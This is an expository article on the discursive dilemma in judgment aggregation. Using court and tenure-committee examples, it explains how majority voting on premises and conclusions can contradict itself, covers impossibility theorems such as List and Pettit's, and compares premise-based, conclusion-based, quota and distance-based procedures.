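# The discursive dilemma in expert panels: aggregating judgments by premises or by conclusion

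## How a majority can accept every premise and reject the conclusion

The discursive dilemma can arise when a group votes on logically connected questions, such as whether each premise of an argument is true and whether its conclusion is true. Even if every member answers consistently, the answers that win a majority may contradict one another. A panel of experts can therefore vote by majority to accept every premise but reject the conclusion. Economists, philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists study the problem as part of judgment aggregation, the theory of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments into collective judgments.

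The usual example is a court of three judges, though three engineers or doctors would work as well. A plaintiff seeks damages for breach of contract. By law, the defendant must pay if and only if the contract was valid and the defendant broke it. *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory* (Mongin, 2012) gives a version in which the judges disagree as follows.

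| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Must the defendant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) |

Each judge on this court reasons consistently. Judge A finds a valid contract but no breach, and so awards nothing. Judge B finds that the defendant did what the plaintiff alleges but that the contract was not valid, and also awards nothing. Judge C finds for the plaintiff on both points and awards damages. A majority therefore finds the contract valid (A and C), a majority finds that the defendant did what the plaintiff alleges (B and C), and a majority awards nothing (A and B). Together, these majority decisions imply that the defendant broke a valid contract but owes nothing for it, which the law rules out and no judge believes.

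The contradiction arises because no judge belongs to all three majorities. Judges A and C hold that the contract was valid, B and C that the defendant broke it, and A and B that the defendant owes nothing. Any two of the court's answers are consistent, since one judge holds both, but no judge holds all three. In any panel, two majorities share at least one member, so majority voting among consistent people cannot produce a contradiction between just two claims. Three majorities need not have a member in common. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) gives an exact test: majority voting is guaranteed to produce consistent answers exactly when the logical restrictions on those answers can be written as a list of conditions that each involve at most two questions.

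### The terms

In the example, the premises are the claims that the contract was valid and that the defendant broke it. The conclusion they are meant to establish is that the defendant must pay. The connection rule is the agreed logical link between them, here "the conclusion is true exactly when both premises are". A profile lists each member's judgment on each question, so the three judges' rows in the table make up one profile. Question-by-question majority voting means taking a separate majority vote on each premise and on the conclusion. A discursive dilemma occurs when this method gives an inconsistent set of collective judgments even though each member's judgments are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* writes the premises as p and q, the conclusion as r, and the connection rule as (p ∧ q) ↔ r. In this notation, the court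 accepts p, q and not-r.

A court in this position has two obvious ways to decide the case. Under the premise-based procedure, it votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them by the connection rule, so the defendant has to pay. Under the conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on the conclusion and takes no collective view of the premises, and the defendant does not have to pay, even though the judges' opinions are the same. Legal theorists call this clash between the two procedures the doctrinal paradox. Mongin insists on distinguishing it from the discursive dilemma, which is a contradiction within the set of claims that the group accepts. For the court, any profile of judgments that produces one also produces the other. The distinction matters for groups that cannot sort their claims into premises and conclusions, because they can still contradict themselves.

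The members must also agree on the connection rule. A judge who accepted both premises but denied that they make the defendant liable could consistently reject the conclusion, and the court would then have an ordinary disagreement about one more claim, the rule itself.

### More premises, wider gaps

When a majority accepts each of two premises, the two majorities share at least one member, who must also accept the conclusion. With three or more premises, the conclusion can get no votes even though a majority accepts each premise. Suppose an argument has k premises, and its conclusion is true exactly when all of them are. Suppose also that each member rejects exactly one premise, and that the rejections are spread evenly, so that one member in k rejects any given premise. Each premise then gets (k − 1)/k of the votes, but the conclusion gets none, because every member rejects one of the premises.

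| Number of premises | Votes for each premise | Votes for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 0% |
| 6 | 83% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 0% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% |

Two panels have assessed a six-premise argument for AI catastrophe step by step. If a panel of six people considered such an argument and each member rejected a different premise, every premise would pass by five votes to one, but the conclusion would fail by six votes to none. Someone who saw only the votes on the premises would probably infer that nearly all of the panel accepted the conclusion, when all six members rejected it.

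A member rejects the conclusion when he or she rejects at least one premise. The share of members who reject the conclusion is therefore at most the sum of the shares who reject each premise, and it reaches that sum when doubts are spread so that no member rejects more than one premise. It is at least the largest of those shares, and equals it when everyone who rejects any other premise also rejects the least popular one. If six premises each have five-sixths support (about 83%), those votes are compatible with any level of support for the conclusion from 0% to 83%. Support would be about 33% (five-sixths to the sixth power) if doubts about different premises were statistically independent.

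*Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit, 2001) states that a dilemma arises when a majority supports each premise but only a minority supports all of them. The principle is the same for any group size or number of premises, but the number of premises affects how much agreement is needed to rule out a dilemma. If every premise has the same level of support, the conclusion is guaranteed a majority only when that level exceeds 1 − 1/(2k), where k is the number of premises. This threshold is 75% for two premises, about 92% for six and 95% for ten.

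### Which way the conflict can run

When the conclusion is equivalent to all the premises together, majority voting can produce only one kind of inconsistency, in which the panel accepts every premise but rejects the conclusion. Anyone who accepts the conclusion must, to be consistent, accept each premise, so every premise gets at least as many votes as the conclusion. A majority for the conclusion therefore guarantees a majority for every premise, and the panel can't accept the conclusion while rejecting a premise.

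The reverse conflict arises when any one of several premises is enough to establish the conclusion. *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) describes a criminal appeal in which the defendant asks the court to overturn his conviction on two grounds, that his confession was coerced and that the jury was improperly selected. Either ground would suffice.

| | Coerced confession? | Improper jury? | Overturn the conviction? |
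|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) |

Two of the three judges think the trial was defective, yet a court that votes ground by ground finds nothing wrong with it. Kornhauser and Sager considered this unfair to the defendant, because A and B would each have overturned the conviction if sitting alone. But they also saw an advantage in settling each ground separately, since the court can then treat coerced confessions, for example, the same way from one case to the next. The arithmetic is the reverse of the earlier case. If there are k routes to the conclusion and each member accepts exactly one, with acceptances evenly spread, every route gets 1/k of the votes and the conclusion gets all of them. With six routes, each route gets about 17% and the conclusion gets 100%.

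This case has the same logical structure as the contract case, with every answer reversed. If the same three judges are asked whether the conviction should stand, the connection rule becomes "the conviction stands exactly when the confession was voluntary and the jury selection proper". Two judges now accept each premise, and two reject the conclusion. Whether a panel accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion, or does the opposite, may therefore depend only on how the questions were worded.

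Some connection rules, which Pettit mentions and sets aside, fall between requiring every premise and requiring only one. For example, a conclusion might hold when at least two of three premises do. Under this rule, a majority can reject a conclusion that the premise votes support, or accept one that they don't. If one member accepts only the first premise, another only the second, and the last all three, then the first two premises win and the rule makes the conclusion true, although two of the three members reject it. If every member reverses every vote, the rule makes the conclusion false, although two members accept it.

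In many arguments outside the law, the conclusion may be true even if the argument fails. Dietrich (2012), in *Judgment Aggregation and the Discursive Dilemma*, gives an example with three claims: that multiculturalism is desirable, that if it is desirable then the state should promote immigration, and that the state should promote immigration. One third of the population accepts all three claims. Another third accepts only the first, and the last third accepts only the second. Each premise has two-thirds support, but two-thirds reject the conclusion, so the conflict has the same form as in the contract case.

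But these premises are sufficient for the conclusion, not necessary for it. A person can think multiculturalism undesirable and still want more immigration, perhaps for economic reasons. Suppose the second third of the population took that view and also accepted the "if" claim. Two-thirds would then reject the first premise and two-thirds would accept the conclusion, without contradiction. Under a one-way connection rule, then, a group that rejects a premise can consistently accept or reject the conclusion. But accepting every premise and rejecting the conclusion is a contradiction under either sort of rule.

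### Where the idea came from

In 1785, before this pattern had a name, the French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet showed that majorities can prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, even though each voter ranks the three options consistently. Grandi rewrites such rankings as answers to three yes-or-no questions. Suppose one voter says yes to "x over y", "y over z" and "x over z", another says yes only to the first, and a third says yes only to the second. Majorities then say yes to the first two questions and no to the third, as in the contract case. Mongin points out that Condorcet himself analysed the result as an inconsistency among propositions.

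Problems with the same structure as the court example appeared several times after that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits such problems to Poisson in 1837 and to the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921, though Grandi dates Vacca's work to 1922. In 1952 Guilbaud, a French scholar of social mathematics, extended Condorcet's analysis from preferences to opinions of every kind. According to Mongin, the founders of the present theory did not know of his work.

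The discussion began in American law with a 1986 article in which Kornhauser and Sager separated the aggregation of judgments from the aggregation of preferences. If one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is mistaken, but if they disagree about which is healthier, at least one of them is wrong. On this view, judges deliver judgments, and the test of a court is whether it reaches the right answer. That is also the natural test for a panel of experts. Much of the article is hopeful about courts with several members. They argue, for instance, that a court will decide like cases alike if each of its judges does. The appeal on two grounds appears only near the end.

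Later writers often trace the contract example to the 1986 article as well, but Mongin points out that the name "doctrinal paradox" first appeared in a 1992 article by Kornhauser, and the contract example in Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993). He adds that the paradox is not in the 1986 article at all. This seems too strong, since the appeal on two grounds is an instance of it and the article describes the outcome as paradoxical.

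In 2001 Pettit extended the problem beyond the courts. In his main example, employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They have agreed to do so only if the danger is serious and the protection would work, and their votes follow the same pattern as in the contract case. He preferred the word "discursive" because the problem requires no legal doctrine, only a group that bases its judgments on reasons. He preferred "dilemma" because each way out has a drawback, although the situation is not strictly paradoxical. On his account, appointment committees and prize juries face the dilemma because they must decide by fixed criteria, and so do political movements and churches that want agreed grounds for their positions. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, explicitly includes expert committees among the groups that face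 it.

Pettit grants that a whole electorate seldom agrees on the considerations that should decide a question. But he argues that even a group whose members share no reasons for its judgments will eventually face the problem, because its past judgments accumulate and begin to have logical implications for new ones. A party that has committed itself to lower taxes and to more spending in some areas has limited what it can consistently decide about spending in the others. If it keeps settling each new question by a separate majority vote, it risks contradicting its own record, even if each of its members is consistent. In 2002 Pettit and the political theorist Christian List proved the first of a series of theorems showing that the problem is not limited to majority voting.

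## Why no rule that settles each question separately can avoid the problem

A panel that settles questions one at a time could require two-thirds support or unanimity instead of a simple majority. But List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that no rule that settles each question separately can always turn consistent individual judgments into consistent collective ones if it also meets a few conditions that majority voting meets.

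The theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two premises and the claim that both are true. It has four conditions.

- The rule works for every profile in which each member answers every question and does so consistently (universal domain).
- The collective judgments also answer every question and are consistent.
- The result does not change if members swap judgments with one another, so no member's opinion has special weight (anonymity).
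- The collective judgment on a claim depends only on which members accept that claim, and it depends on them in the same way for every claim (systematicity).

The last of these has two parts. The first, the independence condition, requires the group to settle each question using only the members' judgments on that question. The second requires the group to apply the same standard to every claim, including denials.

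### The proof

Consider the three judges in the contract case again, but list the denial of the conclusion as the third claim.

| | The contract was valid | The defendant broke it | The defendant need not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Judge B | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Judge C | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each claim has two supporters. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters matters, not which judges they are. Systematicity requires the same number to have the same effect on every claim. The court must therefore accept all three claims or none.

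If the panel accepts all three propositions, it holds that the defendant broke a valid contract and owes nothing, which the connection rule forbids. If it accepts none, it must accept their opposites, because it has to answer every question. It then holds that there was no valid contract and no breach, but that the defendant must pay. The connection rule forbids this too, so no aggregation rule meets all four conditions.

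The argument does not depend on majority voting. List and Pettit point out that even a rule that adopts the minority's view would satisfy anonymity and systematicity. In the contract case, that rule leads to the second contradiction.

For larger groups with an odd number of members, the proof keeps the three judges and adds the other members in pairs. One member of each pair accepts both premises and the conclusion, and the other rejects all three, so each pair adds one supporter to each claim in the table. In a group of nine, every claim then has five supporters, and the same argument applies. In a group with an even number of members, an equal split on the conclusion is enough, because the rule must then accept both the conclusion and its denial, or neither. The problem does not depend on ties, since it also arises in odd-numbered groups.

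A similar construction works for longer arguments. Suppose an argument has six premises and the panel has seven members. Six members each reject a different premise, and the seventh accepts them all. Each premise then has six supporters, but six members also reject the conclusion.

### Weaker conditions, and the questions they affect

Systematicity is the easiest condition to attack. List and Pettit call it demanding, and Mongin argues that it has only technical advantages, because it makes a group ignore what its claims mean. Many groups treat questions differently, for example by requiring more votes to amend a constitution than to pass an ordinary law. Later theorems therefore used weaker assumptions.

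Pauly and van Hees replaced anonymity with the much weaker requirement that no single member dictate every collective judgment. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, extended this approach to a wide range of questions. They proved that if a rule meets the other three conditions, the group either always copies one particular member or always adopts the opposite of that member's judgments. In the court's case, such a rule must make one judge a dictator, because reversing Judge A's findings of a valid contract, no breach and no damages would mean awarding damages for breach of an invalid contract.

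This result holds for any set of questions that meets two conditions. First, some group of three or more answers is contradictory but becomes consistent if any one answer is dropped. "Valid contract, breach, no damages" is such a group. Second, in at least one such group, reversing an even number of answers makes the group consistent. In the court's case, reversing the first two gives "no valid contract, no breach, no damages", which is consistent.

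The connection rule "the conclusion is true exactly when both premises are true or both are false" fails the second test. With this connection rule, an odd-sized panel can stay consistent by accepting exactly those claims that an odd number of its members accept. Few panels would want this voting rule, since one more vote in favour of a claim could defeat it.

Dietrich and List's second theorem drops systematicity and keeps only independence, so the group can decide different questions by different standards. It adds the condition that the group must accept whatever all its members accept. Only a dictatorship meets these conditions, but the theorem applies to fewer sets of questions, because the set must also be path-connected. In a path-connected set, a chain of inferences leads from any answer to any other, and each inference may use further answers from the set as extra premises.

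Nehring and Puppe had earlier proved a theorem with nearly the same test, but they also assumed that extra support for a claim never makes the group abandon it. Dokow and Holzman independently reached the same result as Dietrich and List. They also showed that, for groups of three or more, any set of questions that fails one of the tests allows some rule other than dictatorship. Rankings of three or more options pass all the tests, so Dietrich and List could derive the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties. According to that theorem, only a dictatorship can combine individual rankings into a group ranking under comparable conditions.

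### The veto rule

Whether the court's questions are path-connected depends on whether the judges also vote on the law, and Mongin examines both versions. In the version where they do, if the contract was invalid and the defendant must pay, then the law as stated is false. If the law is false and the defendant need not pay, then the contract was valid. A chain of inferences can therefore lead from the denial of a claim to the claim itself, and the set is path-connected.

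If the judges take the law as given, denials lead only to other denials, and the set is not path-connected. A court can then settle each question separately without ever contradicting itself, by accepting a claim if every judge accepts it and rejecting it otherwise. If the court accepts both premises, every judge accepts both and therefore the conclusion, so the court accepts the conclusion too. If the court accepts the conclusion, every judge accepts both premises, and so does the court. List and Pettit's theorem excludes this rule because the rule treats claims and their denials differently, requiring every vote to accept a claim but only one to reject it.

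*Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) studies rules that set a minimum number of votes for each claim and for each denial. It proves that these quota rules are the only ones that satisfy five conditions: they work for every consistent profile, treat members equally, settle each question separately, never reject a claim because it gained a supporter, and allow every claim to be accepted in some cases and not accepted in others.

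With n members, a quota rule answers every question exactly when the quotas for each claim and its denial add up to at most n + 1. It is consistent exactly when, for every minimal contradiction, the quotas for the k claims involved add up to more than n(k − 1).

For the court, only the veto rule satisfies these inequalities. Let the quotas be a and b for the premises and c for the conclusion. For the court to answer every question without contradiction, the quota for denying a claim must be n + 1 minus the quota for accepting it. The court must not accept both premises and deny the conclusion, so a + b + (n + 1 − c) must be more than 2n, and therefore a + b is at least n + c. It also must not accept the conclusion and reject a premise, so c must be at least a and at least b. Since c is at least a, a + b is at least n + a, so b must be n. By the same reasoning a is n, and therefore so is c.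 The same result holds for any number of premises.

The veto rule is a poor way to find out what a panel thinks. With six premises and twenty members, the panel accepts the conclusion only if all 120 answers on the premises are yes. The result also depends on the wording, because if members were asked whether each premise is false, any one of them could stop the panel from rejecting a premise.

Even the veto rule fails if the judges vote on the law. Suppose one judge thinks that the contract was invalid but that the defendant must pay anyway, and another thinks that the defendant broke a valid contract but need not pay. Both reject the law. The court then rejects the validity of the contract, the duty to pay and the law. This is a contradiction, because a court that finds no valid contract and awards nothing is following the law. The contradiction depends on reading the law as a statement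 about this one case. As Dietrich and List note about a similar example, someone can reject a general rule about what would follow from what without taking any view of the facts, and then the impossibility disappears.

### When the answers are numbers

Expert panels often estimate quantities instead of answering yes or no. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) proved a theorem that covers numbers, grades and other kinds of answer. It applies to every problem they call non-simple, meaning that some combination of answers to three or more questions is inconsistent but becomes consistent if any one answer is left out. Examples include the contract case and many problems in which one quantity depends on two or more others, as when GDP equals output per worker times the number of workers.

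Their Theorem 1 states that, for a non-simple problem, no rule meets all six of these conditions:

- it works for every profile of consistent answers;
- it always gives consistent collective answers;
- it treats members equally;
- if the members split into two camps, each united behind one full set of answers, and one camp wins, that camp would also win if the two camps exchanged answers (pairwise neutrality);
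- the collective answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question (the independence condition);
- the collective answers stay the same if one more member adopts them as his or her own (reinforcement monotonicity).

Each of the common rules fails at least one condition.

| Rule | Conditions it can violate |
|---|---|
| Take the median answer to each question | Consistency |
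| Take the most common answer to each question | Consistency |
| Take the average answer to each question | Consistency, reinforcement monotonicity |
| Take the lowest answer to each question | Consistency, pairwise neutrality |
| Take the most common full set of answers | Independence |
| Take the consistent set closest to the members' sets overall | Independence |
| Let one member decide | Equal treatment |

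On yes-or-no questions, majority voting is equivalent to taking the median answer, and the veto rule to taking the lowest, if "no" counts as lower than "yes". The veto rule kept the court consistent, but taking the lowest answer does not work for numbers in general. Suppose one expert estimates two quantities and their product as 2, 6 and 12, and another estimates them as 3, 5 and 15. The lowest estimates are 2, 5 and 12, which are inconsistent because 2 times 5 is 10.

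The theorem also covers disagreement about how the quantities are related. One can add a question about which formula is right, and count a member's answers as consistent if they fit the formula the member chose.

Dietrich and List think the first four conditions are hard to give up. They find the last two more open to dispute, but show that a rule must meet both to ensure that members never gain by misreporting their views.

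### What each way out costs

#### Leaving questions open

A panel can avoid contradictions by accepting a claim, or its denial, only when a large majority supports it. For an argument with k premises and a conclusion, that majority must be more than k/(k + 1) of the members. List and Pettit write this threshold as (k − 1)/k because they count the conclusion in k.

To see why the threshold works, suppose the panel accepted all k premises and the denial of the conclusion. Fewer than 1/(k + 1) of the members would then reject each of these k + 1 claims. Even if no member rejected more than one claim, the rejecters would make up less than the whole panel, so at least one member would accept all the claims, which no consistent member can do.

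The threshold is two-thirds for two premises, 6/7 (about 86%) for six and 10/11 (about 91%) for ten. Exactly 6/7 is not enough for six premises, because in the seven-member example above, 6/7 of the panel supported each premise and 6/7 supported the denial of the conclusion.

On a panel of twenty with six premises, the quota is 18 votes. Dietrich and List's inequalities allow different quotas for different claims, but this helps little. Even if the panel rejected the conclusion only when all twenty members voted against it, each premise would still need 17 votes.

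The drawback is that the panel may have no answer to the question it cares about most. Suppose each of six premises passes by 18 votes to 2, with different members rejecting each one. Twelve of the twenty members then reject the conclusion and eight accept it, so neither side reaches the quota. The panel accepts all six premises but takes no position on the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit show that it could also accept the logical consequences of the claims that passed and remain consistent. But it would then accept a conclusion that 60% of its members reject, and it would no longer be settling that question by the votes on it.

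List and Pettit expect that most groups that act only on near-agreement would get nothing done. This objection is stronger for a court, which must decide the case, than for an advisory panel, which can report that its members disagree.

#### Restricting the profiles

Majority voting produces consistent collective judgments if the members' disagreements follow a suitable pattern. List and Pettit describe one such pattern, unidimensional alignment, in which the members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. The side that says yes may change from one question to the next, but the order of the line must stay the same. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the collective judgments match that person's judgments, which are consistent.

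The judges in the contract case cannot form such a line, because all three would have to stand at an end and a line has only two. Judge A is the only one who denies the breach, Judge B is the only one who denies that the contract was valid, and Judge C is the only one who would award damages.

Dietrich and List (2026) describe a similar pattern for numerical answers, called comonotonicity, in which, for any two members, one gives an answer at least as high as the other's on every question. If the number of members is odd, one member then has the median answer to every question. Taking the median on each question therefore gives that member's answers, which are consistent.

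In a yes-or-no vote on an argument, comonotonicity means that a more sceptical member rejects everything a less sceptical member rejects, and perhaps more. The conclusion then gets exactly as many votes as the least popular premise. If their doubts are nested in this way, members can disagree strongly without causing a dilemma.

*Majority voting on restricted domains* (Dietrich and List, 2007) identifies several other patterns that keep majority judgments consistent, including some that do not involve ordering the members or the claims.

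A panel cannot choose its members' opinions, so it can check for alignment only after the vote, and it needs another rule if the opinions are not aligned. List and Pettit mention that discussion might bring opinions closer together, but are not sure that it does. A panel may also recruit experts from different fields so that each will notice different weaknesses in an argument. If the experts do notice different weaknesses, their doubts are unlikely to be nested.

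#### Giving one member more say

A group can also give up equal treatment of its members. At the extreme, it adopts one person's judgments whatever the others think. List and Pettit suggest a milder version in which someone such as a chair decides only when the votes produce a contradiction, and the members can appeal. This resolves the contradiction, but the result on the disputed question may be the chair's opinion rather than the panel's.

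#### Dropping the independence condition

The remaining option is to let the members' judgments on one question affect the collective answer to another. Dietrich and List (2026) ask why a group estimating a quantity should ignore its members' views on the inputs that quantity depends on. The same question applies to an argument, because the votes on the premises are relevant to the conclusion.

Mongin gives a reason to keep the condition that the group settles each question only by the votes on it. Under this condition, the person who draws up the list of questions cannot change one answer by adding or removing other questions. The protection is incomplete, because the choice of language for stating the questions can still affect the result.

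Without independence, the court in the contract case can take majority votes on two questions and infer the answer to the third. Dietrich and List's work on quotas also covers sequential rules, under which a group votes on questions in order and earlier decisions bind later ones.

| Questions put to a vote | Answer inferred | Result matches |
|---|---|---|
| Validity and breach | The defendant must pay | Judge C |
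| Validity and payment | There was no breach | Judge A |
| Breach and payment | The contract was not valid | Judge B |

Every order gives a consistent result, but whoever sets the order can choose which judge's position becomes the court's. Choosing the consistent set of answers closest to the judges' own sets does not solve this problem either. If distance is the number of answers that differ, the three judges' positions tie for closest. Each differs from each of the other two by two answers, for a total distance of four, while the only other consistent set (no to everything) has a total of five.

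A group can avoid some of this arbitrariness if its members agree beforehand which questions to vote on and which to answer by inference. List and Pettit call this giving some claims priority over others, and their main example is the premise-based procedure. The prioritised claims must be logically independent of one another, or the votes on them could conflict. But logic alone does not determine which claims should come first. One member may be surer of the premises and infer the conclusion from them, while another may find the conclusion so implausible that they infer some premise must be false.

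## How the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures work

A university committee must decide whether to give a junior academic tenure. Its rules grant tenure exactly when the candidate is excellent at both teaching and research. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006) uses a committee of three, whose votes follow the same pattern as the judges' votes in the contract case. The version below has seven members because some procedures that tie with three give a clear result here.

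| | Excellent at teaching? | Excellent at research? | Grant tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Members 3, 4 and 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Members 6 and 7 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (5 to 2) | Yes (4 to 3) | No (5 to 2) |

### The two procedures step by step

The premise-based procedure needs the connection rule and each member's judgment on every premise. It has two steps.

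1. Take a vote on each premise. Accept the premise if more members accept it than reject it, and otherwise reject it.
2. Apply the connection rule to these answers to find out whether the conclusion is true.

The premise-based procedure produces a collective answer to every question. The committee accepts the teaching premise by 5 to 2 and the research premise by 4 to 3, so it grants tenure.

The conclusion-based procedure needs only each member's judgment on the conclusion, and it has one step.

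1. Take a vote on the conclusion. Accept it if more members accept it than reject it, and otherwise reject it.

The conclusion-based procedure produces a single answer. The committee denies tenure by 5 to 2 and takes no collective position on the candidate's teaching or research. The definitions of both procedures follow *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), by Dietrich and List.

As explained earlier, if a majority accepts a conclusion that requires every premise, a majority also accepts each premise. Such a conclusion therefore passes more easily under the premise-based procedure. When any one premise is enough, the conclusion passes more easily under the conclusion-based procedure.

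According to *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012), the premise-based procedure is guaranteed to be consistent only if majority votes on the premises can never contradict one another. It is guaranteed to give a verdict only if the premises settle the conclusion however the panel votes on them. Arguments with a one-way connection rule, such as the one about multiculturalism and immigration, do not meet the second condition, because rejecting a premise leaves the conclusion open.

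### Other procedures on the same votes

#### Deciding in order of priority

List treats both procedures as special cases of the sequential rules described earlier, under which a group votes on a question only if its previous answers do not settle it. The group considers the premises before the conclusion in the premise-based procedure, and only the conclusion in the conclusion-based procedure.

Suppose the tenure committee votes first on teaching and then on tenure. It accepts that the teaching is excellent but rejects tenure, so it must infer that the candidate's research is not excellent. If it votes on research and then on tenure, it must infer that the teaching is not excellent, although five of the seven members think it is. List wants groups to vote first on questions whose answers can serve as reasons for later decisions. This gives a group some basis for choosing an order, provided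 its members agree on what counts as a reason for each decision.

#### Choosing the closest consistent answers

A distance-based rule evaluates whole sets of answers at once. The version that Endriss and colleagues study counts how many times the members' answers differ from each consistent set and selects the set with the smallest total.

| Teaching, research, tenure | Members who disagree on teaching | Members who disagree on research | Members who disagree on tenure | Total |
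|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| No, yes, no | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| No, no, no | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |

The committee denies tenure because it judges the research not excellent. If the majority answers are consistent, this rule adopts them. If they conflict as the tenure committee's do, it reverses the answer that won by the smallest margin, here the 4 to 3 vote on research. The reversed answer can also be the conclusion. If three members accepted both premises, two accepted only teaching and two accepted only research, the vote on tenure would be the closest, and the committee would grant tenure although four of the seven members opposed it.

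The result depends on how many questions the list devotes to each subject. Suppose the committee answered four differently worded versions of the research question, and each passed by 4 to 3. Reversing all four would add four disagreements, while reversing the answer on teaching or on tenure would add only three. The rule would then keep the research answers unchanged. Endriss and colleagues use this effect in their proofs, where they add copies of a claim to give it more weight.

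They also prove that the closest set is, in general, very hard to compute. This matters little for a short argument, because six premises and an agreed connection rule allow only 64 consistent sets, and a computer can check them all.

#### Passing support along the implications

Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010), in *A General Method for Deciding About Logically Constrained Issues*, propose a rule that starts with the share of members who accept each claim and the share who accept its denial. Whenever several claims together imply another, the implied claim receives at least as much support as the least supported of them. The group repeats this step until the levels of support stop changing, and then accepts each claim that has more support than its denial.

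On the tenure committee, 5/7 of the members think the teaching is excellent and 5/7 oppose tenure. Together these two claims imply that the research is not excellent, so support for that denial rises from 3/7 to 5/7. Only 4/7 think the research is excellent, so the committee rejects the research premise. It also denies tenure, because support for granting it rises only to 4/7, the level of the less supported premise. On a committee of three, every claim and its denial end up with equal support, at 2/3, so the rule leaves all three questions undecided.

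#### Finding reasons for a conclusion vote

Pigozzi, Slavkovik and van der Torre, in *A complete conclusion-based procedure for judgment aggregation*, try to remedy the main defect of a conclusion vote, which is that it gives no reasons. The group first votes on the conclusion. From the combinations of answers on the premises that would lead to that result, it then picks the one with the fewest disagreements with the members' own answers. The answers of members who lost the vote on the conclusion still count. The paper argues that including them gives the decision a broader base and, because it adds more judgments, a better chance of choosing the right reasons if the judgments are independent.

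The tenure committee has voted against tenure, and three combinations of judgments on teaching and research fit that result. Excellent teaching with weaker research produces six disagreements with the members' own judgments, the opposite combination produces eight, and failure on both criteria produces nine. The committee chooses the combination with the fewest disagreements, so it denies tenure because of the research. With only three members, the first two combinations tie, and the committee can say only that the candidate falls short on one of the two criteria.

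| Procedure | Teaching | Research | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conclusion-based | No answer | No answer | No |
| Priority to teaching, then tenure | Yes | No | No |
| Priority to research, then tenure | No | Yes | No |
| Closest consistent set | Yes | No | No |
| Camps and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Conclusion vote with reasons added | Yes | No | No |

Every procedure in the table that denies tenure and answers both premise questions must reject a premise that most members accept. For example, if the committee tells the candidate that the research was not good enough, it gives a reason that only three of its seven members believe.

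### The case for voting on the premises

List connects the two procedures with two ideals of how groups should decide. The comprehensive deliberative account, which favours the premise-based procedure, requires a group to support its decisions with reasons and to settle those reasons collectively. The minimal liberal account, which favours the conclusion-based procedure, holds that a group should decide only what to do and that its members' reasons should remain private. List presents these accounts as extremes and places most political theories somewhere between them.

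Pettit defends the premise-based procedure by considering the people a group has power over. They are protected from arbitrary treatment only if they can ask for the group's reasons, challenge them, and expect the decision to change if the challenge succeeds. This requires the group to act on the reasons it endorses. If the employees in his example endorse both reasons for buying protection against electrocution and then vote against paying for it, a critic can't change the decision by pointing to the group's own views.

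Pettit compares such a group to a person with three conflicting selves who is thinking of buying a Volvo. The economical self wants a car but finds a Volvo too expensive. The ecological self doesn't want a car but thinks a Volvo would be the best choice if they had to get one. The self that wants to keep up with the neighbours wants a car and thinks a Volvo is the best choice. If this person said that a car was desirable and that a Volvo was the best car to get, but refused to buy one because two of the three selves were against it, nobody could reason with that person.

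One could instead hold individual members to account, as when judges publish separate opinions. Pettit replies that groups often outlast their members, and that many are too large for anyone to question each member. He adds that the result of a conclusion vote depends partly on how much the majorities for the different premises overlap, and that this overlap is not a reason for or against anything.

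These replies are weaker for a small panel of experts that gives advice, because its members can each publish their judgments and outsiders can challenge them one by one. The overlap between the majorities also matters to a reader who wants to know what the experts believe, because it is the share of experts who accept every premise.

Another argument for letting the premises decide is consistency over time, since a group that treats its past judgments as premises will not contradict them. But Pettit also allows a group to restore consistency by keeping a new conclusion and giving up an earlier judgment that conflicts with it. His argument therefore requires a group to make its judgments consistent, but not always to let the premises decide.

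Pettit uses this freedom in a case like the criminal appeal described earlier, where two of three judges favour a new trial, one because of inadmissible evidence and the other because of a forced confession, but neither ground wins a majority. He agrees that it would be implausible to refuse the new trial. He suggests that the judges could take the vote for a new trial as a sign that they should revise one of their votes on the two grounds, treat "there was inadmissible evidence or a forced confession" as a single question, or dismiss a ground only when all of them reject it. Each suggestion gives the intuitive result but departs from plain majority voting on the original premises. The court would need to know when to make such exceptions, and Pettit's example relies on the judges' sense that the verdict is wrong.

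### The case for voting on the conclusion

The premise-based procedure can produce a verdict that every member rejects, whereas a conclusion vote never produces one that most members reject. Pigozzi and colleagues repeat an example from the economist Klaus Nehring, in which a defendant owes damages exactly when he had a duty to take care, he was negligent, and his negligence caused the damage. Each of three judges rejects a different one of these claims, so all three think that he owes nothing. But each claim passes by 2 to 1, so under the premise-based procedure he has to pay.

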